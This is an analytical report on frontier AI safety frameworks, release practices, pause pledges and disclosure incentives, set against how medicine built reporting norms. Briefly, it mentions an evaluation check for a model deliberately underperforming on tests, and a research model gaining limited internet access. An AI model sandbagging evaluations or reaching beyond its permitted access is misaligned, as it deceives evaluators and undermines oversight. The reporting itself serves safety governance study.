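| Higher threshold | Replaces the scarce experts that a team would need for a novel weapon | "Critical": enables an expert to develop a very dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process without people | A "critical" level: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
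| Point of comparison | The best AI models of 2023 (higher threshold only) | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | An internal body that must approve a safety case |

Google's wording for its critical level is from version 3.0, the one before the current framework.

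Anthropic and OpenAI sort potential attackers by training, while Google sorts them by resources. An experienced virologist working alone with little money would count as low-resourced under Google's threshold but not as a novice under OpenAI's. The developers also measure a model's extra help against different baselines. Almost any current model offers a lot of extra help compared with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but less compared with the best models of 2023.

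Thresholds also change over time. In 2025, Anthropic's higher threshold concerned help for "moderately resourced state programs". It now concerns whether a team with, for example, millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must also be able to cause consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The new threshold is more precise, but the change means that Anthropic's verdicts from the two years are not directly comparable.

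The frameworks say little about which test results would count. Anthropic says it can't yet give much detail in advance and instead asks for a strong argument that a model is safe. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes separate assessments for the tracked and critical levels, fixed question sets, outside testing, and a check for whether the model noticed the tests and deliberately did badly. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then estimates the remaining risk.

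Developers also differ in what they do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level, and also during development if the model is at the Critical level. When a model reaches Anthropic's higher threshold, the company plans to cover more uses with protections at least as strong as its current ones, and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats. It recommends much more for the whole industry, including security at roughly RAND's level 4, but doesn't promise to meet that recommendation if other developers don't.

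Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all make the final decision on deployment themselves. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, must also approve a deployment if the case for it depends heavily on the dangers that rival models already pose. OpenAI's leaders can override their advisory group. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind can't deploy a model broadly until a designated body approves the model's safety case. However, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell which body could stop a release against executives' wishes.

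OpenAI's column may soon be out of date, because the company has been rewriting its Preparedness Framework since August 2026. OpenAI also has a second framework, which explains how its practices fit California's and the EU's requirements, but the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

### The Frontier Model Forum's common threshold

Developers agree more on biology than these differences suggest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (May 2025) found that the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI use slight variations of one core threshold. A model crosses it if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them.

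The companies agree less on how to apply this standard. They all qualify the help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledges that each developer has to judge what that means. They also disagree on the point of comparison. If a developer compares each model with the tools available at the time, every new model may look only slightly more dangerous than those tools, even as the absolute danger grows. Comparing with the tools available in a fixed year avoids this problem but becomes less realistic as time passes.

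Amazon's threshold requires that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, and Meta's includes "consistently" carrying out complex laboratory work. OpenAI's threshold has no such word, so a model that occasionally helped a novice succeed might meet OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's.

OpenAI and Microsoft have similar rules for helping people with some technical training, but they label those people differently. OpenAI calls someone with a basic relevant technical background a "novice", and Microsoft calls someone with a science or engineering education a "medium-skilled actor". Both companies rate giving such a person meaningful help with a known weapon as "High".

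The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence, since no single test is likely to be conclusive. It lists five abilities to examine: expert-level reasoning about possible threats, help with getting materials and equipment, help with design and troubleshooting, help with releasing a weapon, and autonomous biological research. It doesn't specify how many of these abilities a model must have or how strong they must be, and it says the right combination of evidence is unclear.

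The brief was still useful because it gave six companies a shared description of the danger, to which a later agreement could add numbers. But the companies fully agreed only on help for low-skilled people, and Anthropic already treats its public models as capable of providing it. The harder decisions now concern help for experts with new weapons. The Forum found only that several companies thought a threshold for such help was important.

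### Who gets the model first

OpenAI tried staged release with GPT-2 in 2019. It published a small version in February, larger ones over the following months and the full model in November, which gave people time to look for misuse. Once the full weights were public, OpenAI could no longer restrict access to them. With GPT-3 the next year, it kept the weights private and gave customers access through an online interface, so it could approve them gradually and revoke their access.

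By April 2026 the purpose had changed. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start over attackers.

Google did much the same that autumn. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that the model went first to trusted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program, and that paying developers and subscribers would get it next, before a wider release. Google used the same approach for its next model four weeks later, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon*.

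OpenAI applied more of its restrictions before launch. In August 2026 it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model.

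Within half a year, three rival developers slowed or narrowed the release of a model because of its hacking ability. This looks like the beginning of an informal norm. Each company decided for itself when a model was dangerous enough to hold back and who could have it first. A small hospital may run the same vulnerable software as a large bank but be much less likely to get early access. Researchers outside the chosen group can't check the developer's claims about the model, and the group's head start lasts only until someone else releases a comparable model to everyone.

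Open-weight release rules out most of these options because the developer can't recall the copies. It can publish a usage policy but can't see who breaks it. Users can train away the model's refusals or leave out the filters, and guarding the weights no longer serves a purpose. The developer can still release smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but it has to rely almost entirely on testing beforehand and deciding whether to withhold the model. An open-weight developer therefore needs better tests than a company that can correct its mistakes after launch.

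### Grades from a critic

The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks. Its AI Safety Index grades companies on how they manage those and other risks. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts assessed nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. The grades below come from the institute's summary, in which an A is worth 4 points.

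| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

These scores average the reviewers' opinions, so the second decimal place means very little. Each reviewer read the evidence, graded each area and decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. The reviewers also worked within a campaigning organisation's criteria, and several of them share its fears about advanced AI, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out. One of the six areas is "existential safety", where no company scored above a D+. Someone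 who thinks human extinction is a remote worry would want to leave that area out, but Anthropic would still come first because it leads five of the six.

The institute supplemented public evidence with a survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it, and they were the four lowest-ranked companies. Companies that don't answer surveys may well be less careful, but they also lose the chance to tell reviewers about good practices they haven't published. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before the news of the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's restrictions on Astra.

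Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models. Its customers decide how to adapt and deploy a model and can add the safety controls they need, and the company considers it dangerous in itself for a few firms to decide privately what is safe for everyone. Mistral has a point about monitoring and access, which an open-weight developer can't control, but that doesn't explain why it lacks a full safety framework. Meta had published one by early 2025, when it was also releasing open-weight models.

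### The retreat from pausing

The Index's most important finding, which doesn't depend on anyone's grading, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. All four are among the eight companies that METR credited with conditions for halting development.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. It removed the pledge in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections. The company also added a public safety roadmap and now promises risk reports every three to six months.

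Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

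These conditions became less hypothetical in November, when Anthropic declared the research threshold met (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). But Google and OpenAI were releasing rival models every few weeks, so Anthropic would struggle to show that nobody else was close.

OpenAI's older framework allowed further development of a model only if its risk scored "high" or below after safeguards. The current one requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a Critical model, so the limit now depends more on what OpenAI considers sufficient.

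The person who led Anthropic's rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. The post accepts that the company was responsible for giving people a firmer impression. That description of the old pledge is fair, but the pledge still had some force because Anthropic would have had to break it, or hurriedly rewrite it, in public. Under the new policy, Anthropic can continue in the same circumstances without breaking any promise.

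Outside reviews may make up for part of the loss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR saw a private version of the risk report and other internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so.

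Developers do still pause work on their models. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused in response to a problem, and it also decided when to resume.

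## Why has no consensus on safety best practice formed?

In 2023, experts seemed close to agreement on safety practices. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) listed 50 steps that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might take to reduce risk. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Of the 92 experts invited to rate the list, 51 responded. On average they agreed with all 50 practices, and 98% agreed that companies should assess a model's risks before deploying it. Only 4.5% of their 2,285 ratings expressed any disagreement.

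In September 2026, six large AI companies signed an accord with the White House, agreeing to meet regularly to establish best practices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. This suggests that experts had not settled on best practices in 2023.

### What the 51 experts agreed to

About half the respondents (25) worked at AI companies, and 13 each came from academia and civil society. Schuett and colleagues chose people with a record in AI safety and governance, and admit that they probably favoured people they knew. Such a list would have included few sceptics. The respondents answered anonymously, took a median of 11 minutes, and did not speak for their employers.

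The statements were also easy to accept. One was that companies should establish "appropriate safety restrictions" for powerful models, which leaves open what counts as appropriate. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), that statement averaged 1.8. Two specific restrictions had less support, with averages of 1.3 for releasing models in stages and 1.2 for offering them only through an online interface. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement, and call this "a feature, not a bug", because broad support gives later negotiators something to build on.

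Support in the survey was a poor guide to what companies did next. Support for pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities averaged 1.6, but four leading developers have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Notifying a government before deployment was among the five least popular practices, with an average of 0.9, but some of the same developers now let British and American government institutes test major models before release.

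Other practices, such as publishing a safety framework, have spread, and companies are still signing general statements. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in December 2026 several companies accepted ten principles for responsible development.

During the survey, 21 of the invited experts attended a workshop on what was holding back best practice. One participant distinguished between obstacles to identifying best practice and obstacles to getting companies to adopt it. Poor tests are an example of the first, and commercial races are an example of the second. The distinction is useful because the two problems need different solutions.

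### Disagreement about the danger

Experts worry about different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The experts chose the three risks that concerned them most from a list of 24. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was among the three for 26.8% of them, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had chosen at random.

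The same experts agreed much more about who should act. For nearly all the risks, their median rating for developers of general-purpose models was "highly" or "primarily" responsible, as it was for governments, regulators and standards bodies.

Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with safety concepts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about these concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But their lack of concern could instead explain their unfamiliarity, since people who find a danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it.

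Differences over risk affect what companies promise. Maynard's paper *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, from Future of Being Human, traces how OpenAI has handled persuasion. OpenAI's 2023 framework treated persuasion as seriously as cyberattacks and gave it its own scale from low to critical. The company removed persuasion in April 2025, when it limited the framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. In May 2026, OpenAI included a similar category, harmful manipulation, in a separate document written to meet Californian and European rules. Maynard found little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in between.

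Biological weapons are a good test of whether disagreement about risk is the main obstacle to consensus, because the companies largely agree about the danger. Six large developers use almost the same core threshold for helping novices. If disagreement were the main obstacle, these developers should by now share tests and decision rules for biology, and they don't.

### Immature measurement

Companies have no established method for deciding whether a model is safe, so they have no best practice to follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that companies can borrow security practices from ordinary cybersecurity, but that analysing the risks of advanced AI "may require methods that do not yet exist". The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found no clear methods for setting an acceptable level of risk, linking a model's capabilities to that level, or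 choosing safeguards to match.

Practice inside companies seems improvised too. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build safety benchmarks, cites evidence that safety testing is often ad hoc. Practitioners build internal tools that they consider more relevant than public benchmarks, but rarely share them.

This helps explain why companies' thresholds rely on words such as "significant" and "meaningful". But developers often don't report the settings they used or print a harmless sample question, though neither requires a scientific advance.

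It is also hard to blame a lack of measurement methods for companies' limited progress on security. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies had done least to fulfil their voluntary commitments on securing model weights, and most on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content. Outsiders may underrate companies' security because companies have good reasons to keep the details private. Still, protecting computer systems from thieves is a mature field, so companies should have done relatively well at it if measurement were the main obstacle.

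### Two games of disclosure

Commercial rivalry could explain why companies neglect practices they already understand. Suppose two firms, A and B, each choose whether to disclose or withhold their safety test results. Disclosure builds trust in the whole industry but shows competitors and critics where a firm is weak. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first in each cell.

| | B discloses | B withholds |
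|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A withholds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B discloses, A gets 3 by disclosing and 4 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets 0 by disclosing and 1 by withholding. A therefore does better by withholding in either case. To put it more generally, let p be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will disclose. A's expected payoffs are

disclose: 3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

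withhold: 4p + 1 × (1 − p) = 3p + 1

Withholding yields 1 more for every value of p. B faces the same choice, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both withhold and get 1 each although both could have had 3.

Trust wouldn't make A disclose, because A would withhold even if it were certain that B would disclose, so someone has to change the payoffs. Suppose a regulator catches a firm that withholds with probability q and fines it f. Withholding is then worth 3p + 1 − qf on average, so disclosure is the better choice only if qf is greater than 1. A regulator that catches a quarter of the firms that withhold would need a fine above 4, which is the most a firm can gain in the game.

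Now suppose that firms value a trusted industry a little more, and gain less from being the only one to withhold.

| | B discloses | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The expected payoffs become

disclose: 4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

withhold: 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Disclosure is better for A when 4p > 2p + 1, or p > ½, so A should disclose if it thinks B is more likely than not to disclose. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance game. It is stable for both firms to disclose or for both to withhold, because neither gains by changing course alone. To reach the better outcome, each firm needs a good reason to expect that the other will disclose, but a fine isn't necessary.

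A firm's promise to disclose may not be enough to convince its rival. A firm that plans to withhold gets 3 if its rival discloses and only 1 if its rival withholds, so it also has a motive to promise disclosure. An independent check would be more convincing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors with secure access to non-public information verify developers' safety claims. The main aim is to stop companies from "grading their own homework", but rivals could also rely on the audits.

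*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that repetition can also make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. Suppose each firm discloses until the other withholds and then withholds for good, and that each round has a probability d of being followed by another. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, continued disclosure is worth 3 / (1 − d), while withholding now is worth 4 + d / (1 − d). Disclosure is worth more if d is above one third.

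Leading developers release models every few weeks, so they easily meet that condition, unless one of them expects its next model to give it a decisive lead. They must also be able to tell when a rival has withheld something, which is often impossible from outside.

### Which game are developers playing?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely, and the unsafe move also brought a higher immediate payoff. Every unsafe move raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round.

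Theory suggests that the size of the risk should matter a great deal. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a similar race and finds a zone in which everyone would be better off if all were careful, but careless conduct spreads anyway. With s as the speed of careless development relative to careful development, the zone covers disaster risks between

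1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s)

For s = 1.5, the zone runs from 33% to 78%. Carelessness is better even for the group below that range, and careful conduct prevails without intervention above it.

The 60% group was inside this zone and the 90% group was above it, but the two groups made unsafe moves about equally often. (The two games differ in their details, so this is only a rough test of the theory.) The players' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. Both results went against hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance.

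In an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players' odds of making an unsafe move were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if a rival had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though the evidence for this was weaker. The researchers found these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, and people in an experiment aren't companies with shareholders, so the findings need to be replicated. The patterns fit an assurance game, in which a player's best move depends on what the other player will do, but players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may also copy each other.

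Company leaders describe their own position similarly. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. GovAI notes that the company's new policy promises to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace at the 2026 World Economic Forum but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

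A firm in an assurance game would say these things, but so would a firm in a prisoner's dilemma, because it also gains when its rivals hold back. Firms' conduct is slightly better evidence of which game they are in. Several leading developers published safety test results for years before any law required it, so the temptation to withhold them can't have been overwhelming. But most large developers stay silent about their training data, even though a few smaller competitors are open about theirs. The game therefore probably differs from one practice to another.

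Rivalry also seems to affect companies more than it affects their employees' opinions. In the 2023 survey, company staff were more supportive of letting rival labs examine a model before release (average 1.2) than academics (0.3) or civil society (0.2). The groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that staff opposed cooperation.

### Secrecy and antitrust law

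Competitors that agree on when to release their products may be breaking the law. This became a pressing issue on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its most advanced work until safety research could catch up. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a deal to slow down could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Amodei wanted the US government to consider a limited exemption.

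American officials were unenthusiastic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, offered to meet with any leading lab that had a concern. No lab had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He spoke within a week of Amodei's essay, so the labs had had little time to ask, but participants in the 2023 workshop had already named antitrust as an obstacle.

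Companies do have some reason to be nervous about antitrust law. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by mid-2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In April 2026, Woodward's predecessor said the department was open to "creative solutions" but was monitoring cooperation among AI companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Private parties can also sue, whatever officials think. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance.

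The antitrust risk depends heavily on the practice and is highest for a joint slowdown. Common technical standards can raise questions because they affect product design. Sharing information about attacks and vulnerabilities is much safer, since a 2014 government statement covers similar exchanges in cybersecurity. A company doesn't need an agreement to publish its own test settings. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results. Antitrust law may well have discouraged joint pauses, but it doesn't justify a model report that lacks detail.

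Legal risk is another cause of secrecy. Workshop participants feared that a company's own record of known risks could be used against it in court, which would give companies a reason to write less down. Secrecy slows the search for best practice, because nobody can tell which company's internal tests work best if outsiders haven't seen them. But companies keep many of these secrets because of competition, so it is hard to say how much secrecy alone explains the lack of consensus.

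### Different businesses, different countries

Some practices suit only some companies. Open-weight developers, for example, can't monitor their users. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no international consensus on how to govern open-weight models. Companies that sell mainly to businesses also tend to disclose more than those with a large consumer audience.

Differences in business model can't fully explain the lack of consensus, however. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all keep the weights of their leading models private and sell to both businesses and consumers, yet they define biological risk in different ways. Microsoft and Amazon have longer experience of running a large company, but in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* they scored 25% and 21% for governance, while Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35%. The study suggests that AI may need new kinds of governance,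 that older companies may not have applied what they know, or that companies with less capable models may feel less pressure to write detailed frameworks.

Companies' practices also depend on their country. The Future of Life Institute warned in 2025 that its index graded Chinese companies on self-governance and public disclosure, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China already regulated advanced AI, so companies there had less need for voluntary rules. Chinese organisations also write their own frameworks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites the second version of one, which Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2026.

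National rivalry can block agreement more directly. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because it would let China get ahead, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). This is the same disclosure game, played between countries instead of firms. The rivalry is a serious obstacle to a global pause, but it doesn't explain why companies in the same American state can't agree on what to put in a model report.

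### Models that outrun the committee

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow and says that AI models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If a committee had spent those years choosing a coding test, every new model might have been able to pass it by the time the committee finished.

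This is a good reason not to fix a particular test or passing score. Other practices stay useful for much longer. The model card headings from 2019 still make sense, and so do most of the 50 statements from 2023. One of those statements is that at least two people should approve critical decisions about a model, which will be sound advice however capable models become.

### Who gets to decide?

In 2022, Cohere wrote recommendations for the whole industry with OpenAI and AI21 Labs. By September 2026, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was arguing that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them set everyone else's rules, InfoCom reported. Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. As AI Central points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold gains some influence over when a competitor's model can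 go on sale.

In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue that developers' safety claims became acceptable because of the practices built around tools such as red teaming, not because the tools could guarantee safety. They also find too little diversity and participation in those practices. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to cause harm, but they have no special authority over how much harm the public should accept. One respondent to the 2023 survey suggested involving citizens' assemblies in that decision.

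Doubts about legitimacy would probably do more to stop people from accepting a detailed standard than they have done so far to prevent one. The leading developers have not yet agreed on a common release standard, so their critics have had none to reject.

### Is there more agreement than it seems?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a high level of agreement among experts from different companies and countries. It also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. On this view, the main problem is that companies don't do what the field already roughly knows they should.

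The 2023 survey, the overlap between safety frameworks and the shared biology threshold all point to real agreement on the main topics in AI safety practice. That agreement does not extend to deciding whether to release a particular model. Experts have not agreed on how much risk is too much or which results would show it, and companies differ over who can stop a launch.

### The case for waiting

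There is also a reasonable argument for not settling these questions yet. If the industry had adopted a standard virology test in early 2025, it might have chosen the single-answer version, which could not distinguish OpenAI's o3 from the older o1. Every company might then have kept reporting a score that no longer measured progress.

A standard based on today's frameworks would also miss the same risks they do. Maynard argues that companies tend to select risks that are measurable, severe and auditable, and that they can address with little competitive disadvantage. Persuasion fit those criteria poorly, and an early consensus could have made its removal permanent.

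Incumbents might benefit as well, because a large company can absorb the cost of auditors and extra paperwork much more easily than a start-up. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts recalled a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* favors flexible public commitments, because detailed rules written in advance can be too prescriptive and harm innovation.

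These arguments are strong against setting fixed tests and thresholds, but much weaker against agreeing on what a report should contain. A common format could require developers to name their test and explain why they chose it, and still leave them free to switch to a better one. Delaying such a format also makes it harder for the field to learn from companies' different approaches, because that requires companies to publish enough for others to compare the results, and they often don't.

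### Rivalry and measurement

Immature measurement and commercial rivalry are the explanations best supported by these tests, and they explain different parts of the problem. Even a developer with no competitors would struggle to say what test score shows that a model is safe to release, so poor measurement is enough to explain the lack of agreed thresholds. Rivalry better explains why companies neglect or abandon practices they understand, as they have with pausing. Antitrust law, business models and national differences each affect particular practices, but they leave too many disagreements between similar companies unexplained.

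Rivalry and secrecy are hard to separate as causes because each reinforces the other. Poor measurement and rapid progress are also hard to separate, because better models keep making old tests useless. No one yet knows how often developers face a prisoner's dilemma and how often they only lack assurance that others will cooperate.

Independent audits could help answer that last question. Suppose auditors confirmed that all of a company's main rivals were maintaining an expensive safeguard. If the company then maintained it too, a lack of assurance had probably been the obstacle. If it dropped the safeguard anyway, it would need a penalty to make it comply.

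## How did medicine and biology set norms for their own research?

Medical researchers agreed on how to report clinical trials, and biologists agreed on safety rules for a new kind of genetic experiment, even though drug companies have rivals and scientists race one another to publish. Goodwill helped, but so did the threat of penalties, since journals could refuse to publish a trial and the US government could refuse to fund an experiment.

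### Missing trials and missing details

In a randomised clinical trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo, then see which group does better. Doctors usually change their practice because of several trials, so they can go badly wrong if they see only the successful ones. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective in any one trial. If its maker runs 20 trials, the probability of at least one apparent success is

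1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The company could publish that trial and withhold the other 19. Researchers can do something similar within a single trial by measuring many outcomes, such as blood pressure, strokes and deaths, and reporting only the one that improved.

In *Clinical Trial Registration* (2004), the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) admitted that editors, like researchers, were less interested in trials that had failed or were inconclusive. The committee thought results that threatened someone's financial interests were particularly likely to stay hidden. *The ICMJE and URM* says people had argued about this in medical journals for more than 30 years. According to *Compliance of clinical trial registries with the World Health Organization*, the editors acted after failures to report the harms of antidepressants.

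Published reports had gaps too. If the doctor enrolling patients can see which treatment comes next, they might save the new drug for someone healthier. Researchers prevent this by hiding the sequence from the doctor, which is called allocation concealment. Readers can't tell whether the researchers did this unless it is in the report.

### The CONSORT checklist

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist of what a trial report should contain. A group of trial researchers, statisticians, epidemiologists and journal editors published it in 1996 and revised it in 2001 and 2010. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items and a diagram for tracking patients through the trial. Researchers should report the main outcome they chose in advance, any important changes they made after the trial began, how they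 looked for harms, and who funded the trial. Like STREAM, a similar checklist for tests of AI models' knowledge of weapons, CONSORT covers only the report, not the quality of the trial.

For the 2025 revision, the group first collected published criticism of the old checklist and evidence about which omissions matter. It then surveyed statisticians, doctors, editors, patient representatives and others in three rounds, with 317 people in the first and 290 in the last. Thirty experts discussed the results over two days. They held anonymous polls where they disagreed, but didn't require a fixed majority to decide. A smaller executive group drafted the final wording.

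One of the seven new items covers the authors' conflicts of interest. This seems basic, but it was added only after 29 years, so medicine evidently began using the list before it was complete.

### Does endorsing a checklist help?

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review combined 50 earlier evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Its main comparison was between journals that endorsed CONSORT and journals that didn't, on 27 measures: the 22 items on the 2001 checklist, four details about who knew which treatment patients were getting, and a total score. Reports in the endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of the 27. The table gives a selection.

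| What the report should describe | Share of adequate reports in endorsing journals, relative to others | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 1.81 | 1.25 to 2.61 |
| Choice of sample size | 1.61 | 1.13 to 2.29 |
| Method of randomisation | 1.59 | 1.38 to 1.84 |
| Scientific background | 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.14 |
| Treatments | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Which patients could take part | 0.95 | 0.56 to 1.62 |

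Trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe allocation concealment adequately. Five differences (the first four in the table and the total score) were significant at the 1% level. Chance alone would produce about 0.27 such results on average in 27 comparisons, so it is a poor explanation for five.

But the endorsing journals may simply have had better editors or attracted more careful researchers. None of the evaluations randomly assigned journals to endorse CONSORT, and many of the evaluations were small or of doubtful quality. Three of the review's five authors disclose that they lead the CONSORT group.

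However, endorsement often meant very little. A journal counted as endorsing CONSORT if it recommended the checklist in its instructions to authors, and Turner and colleagues couldn't find out how many editors checked. A journal that enforced the checklist might see a bigger improvement. The largest differences were in technical details that researchers easily leave out, whereas nearly everyone describes the treatment anyway. This is roughly what one would expect if the checklist caused some of the improvement.

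### No registration, no publication

Reporting checklists don't help when a trial is never reported. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) therefore announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 only if the researchers had entered it in a free public registry by the time the first patient enrolled. Trials already under way had until 13 September to register. Each entry had to include the hypothesis, the primary and secondary outcomes, the target number of patients and the funding source. Anyone could then look for trials that were never published, or compare a published paper with the original plan.

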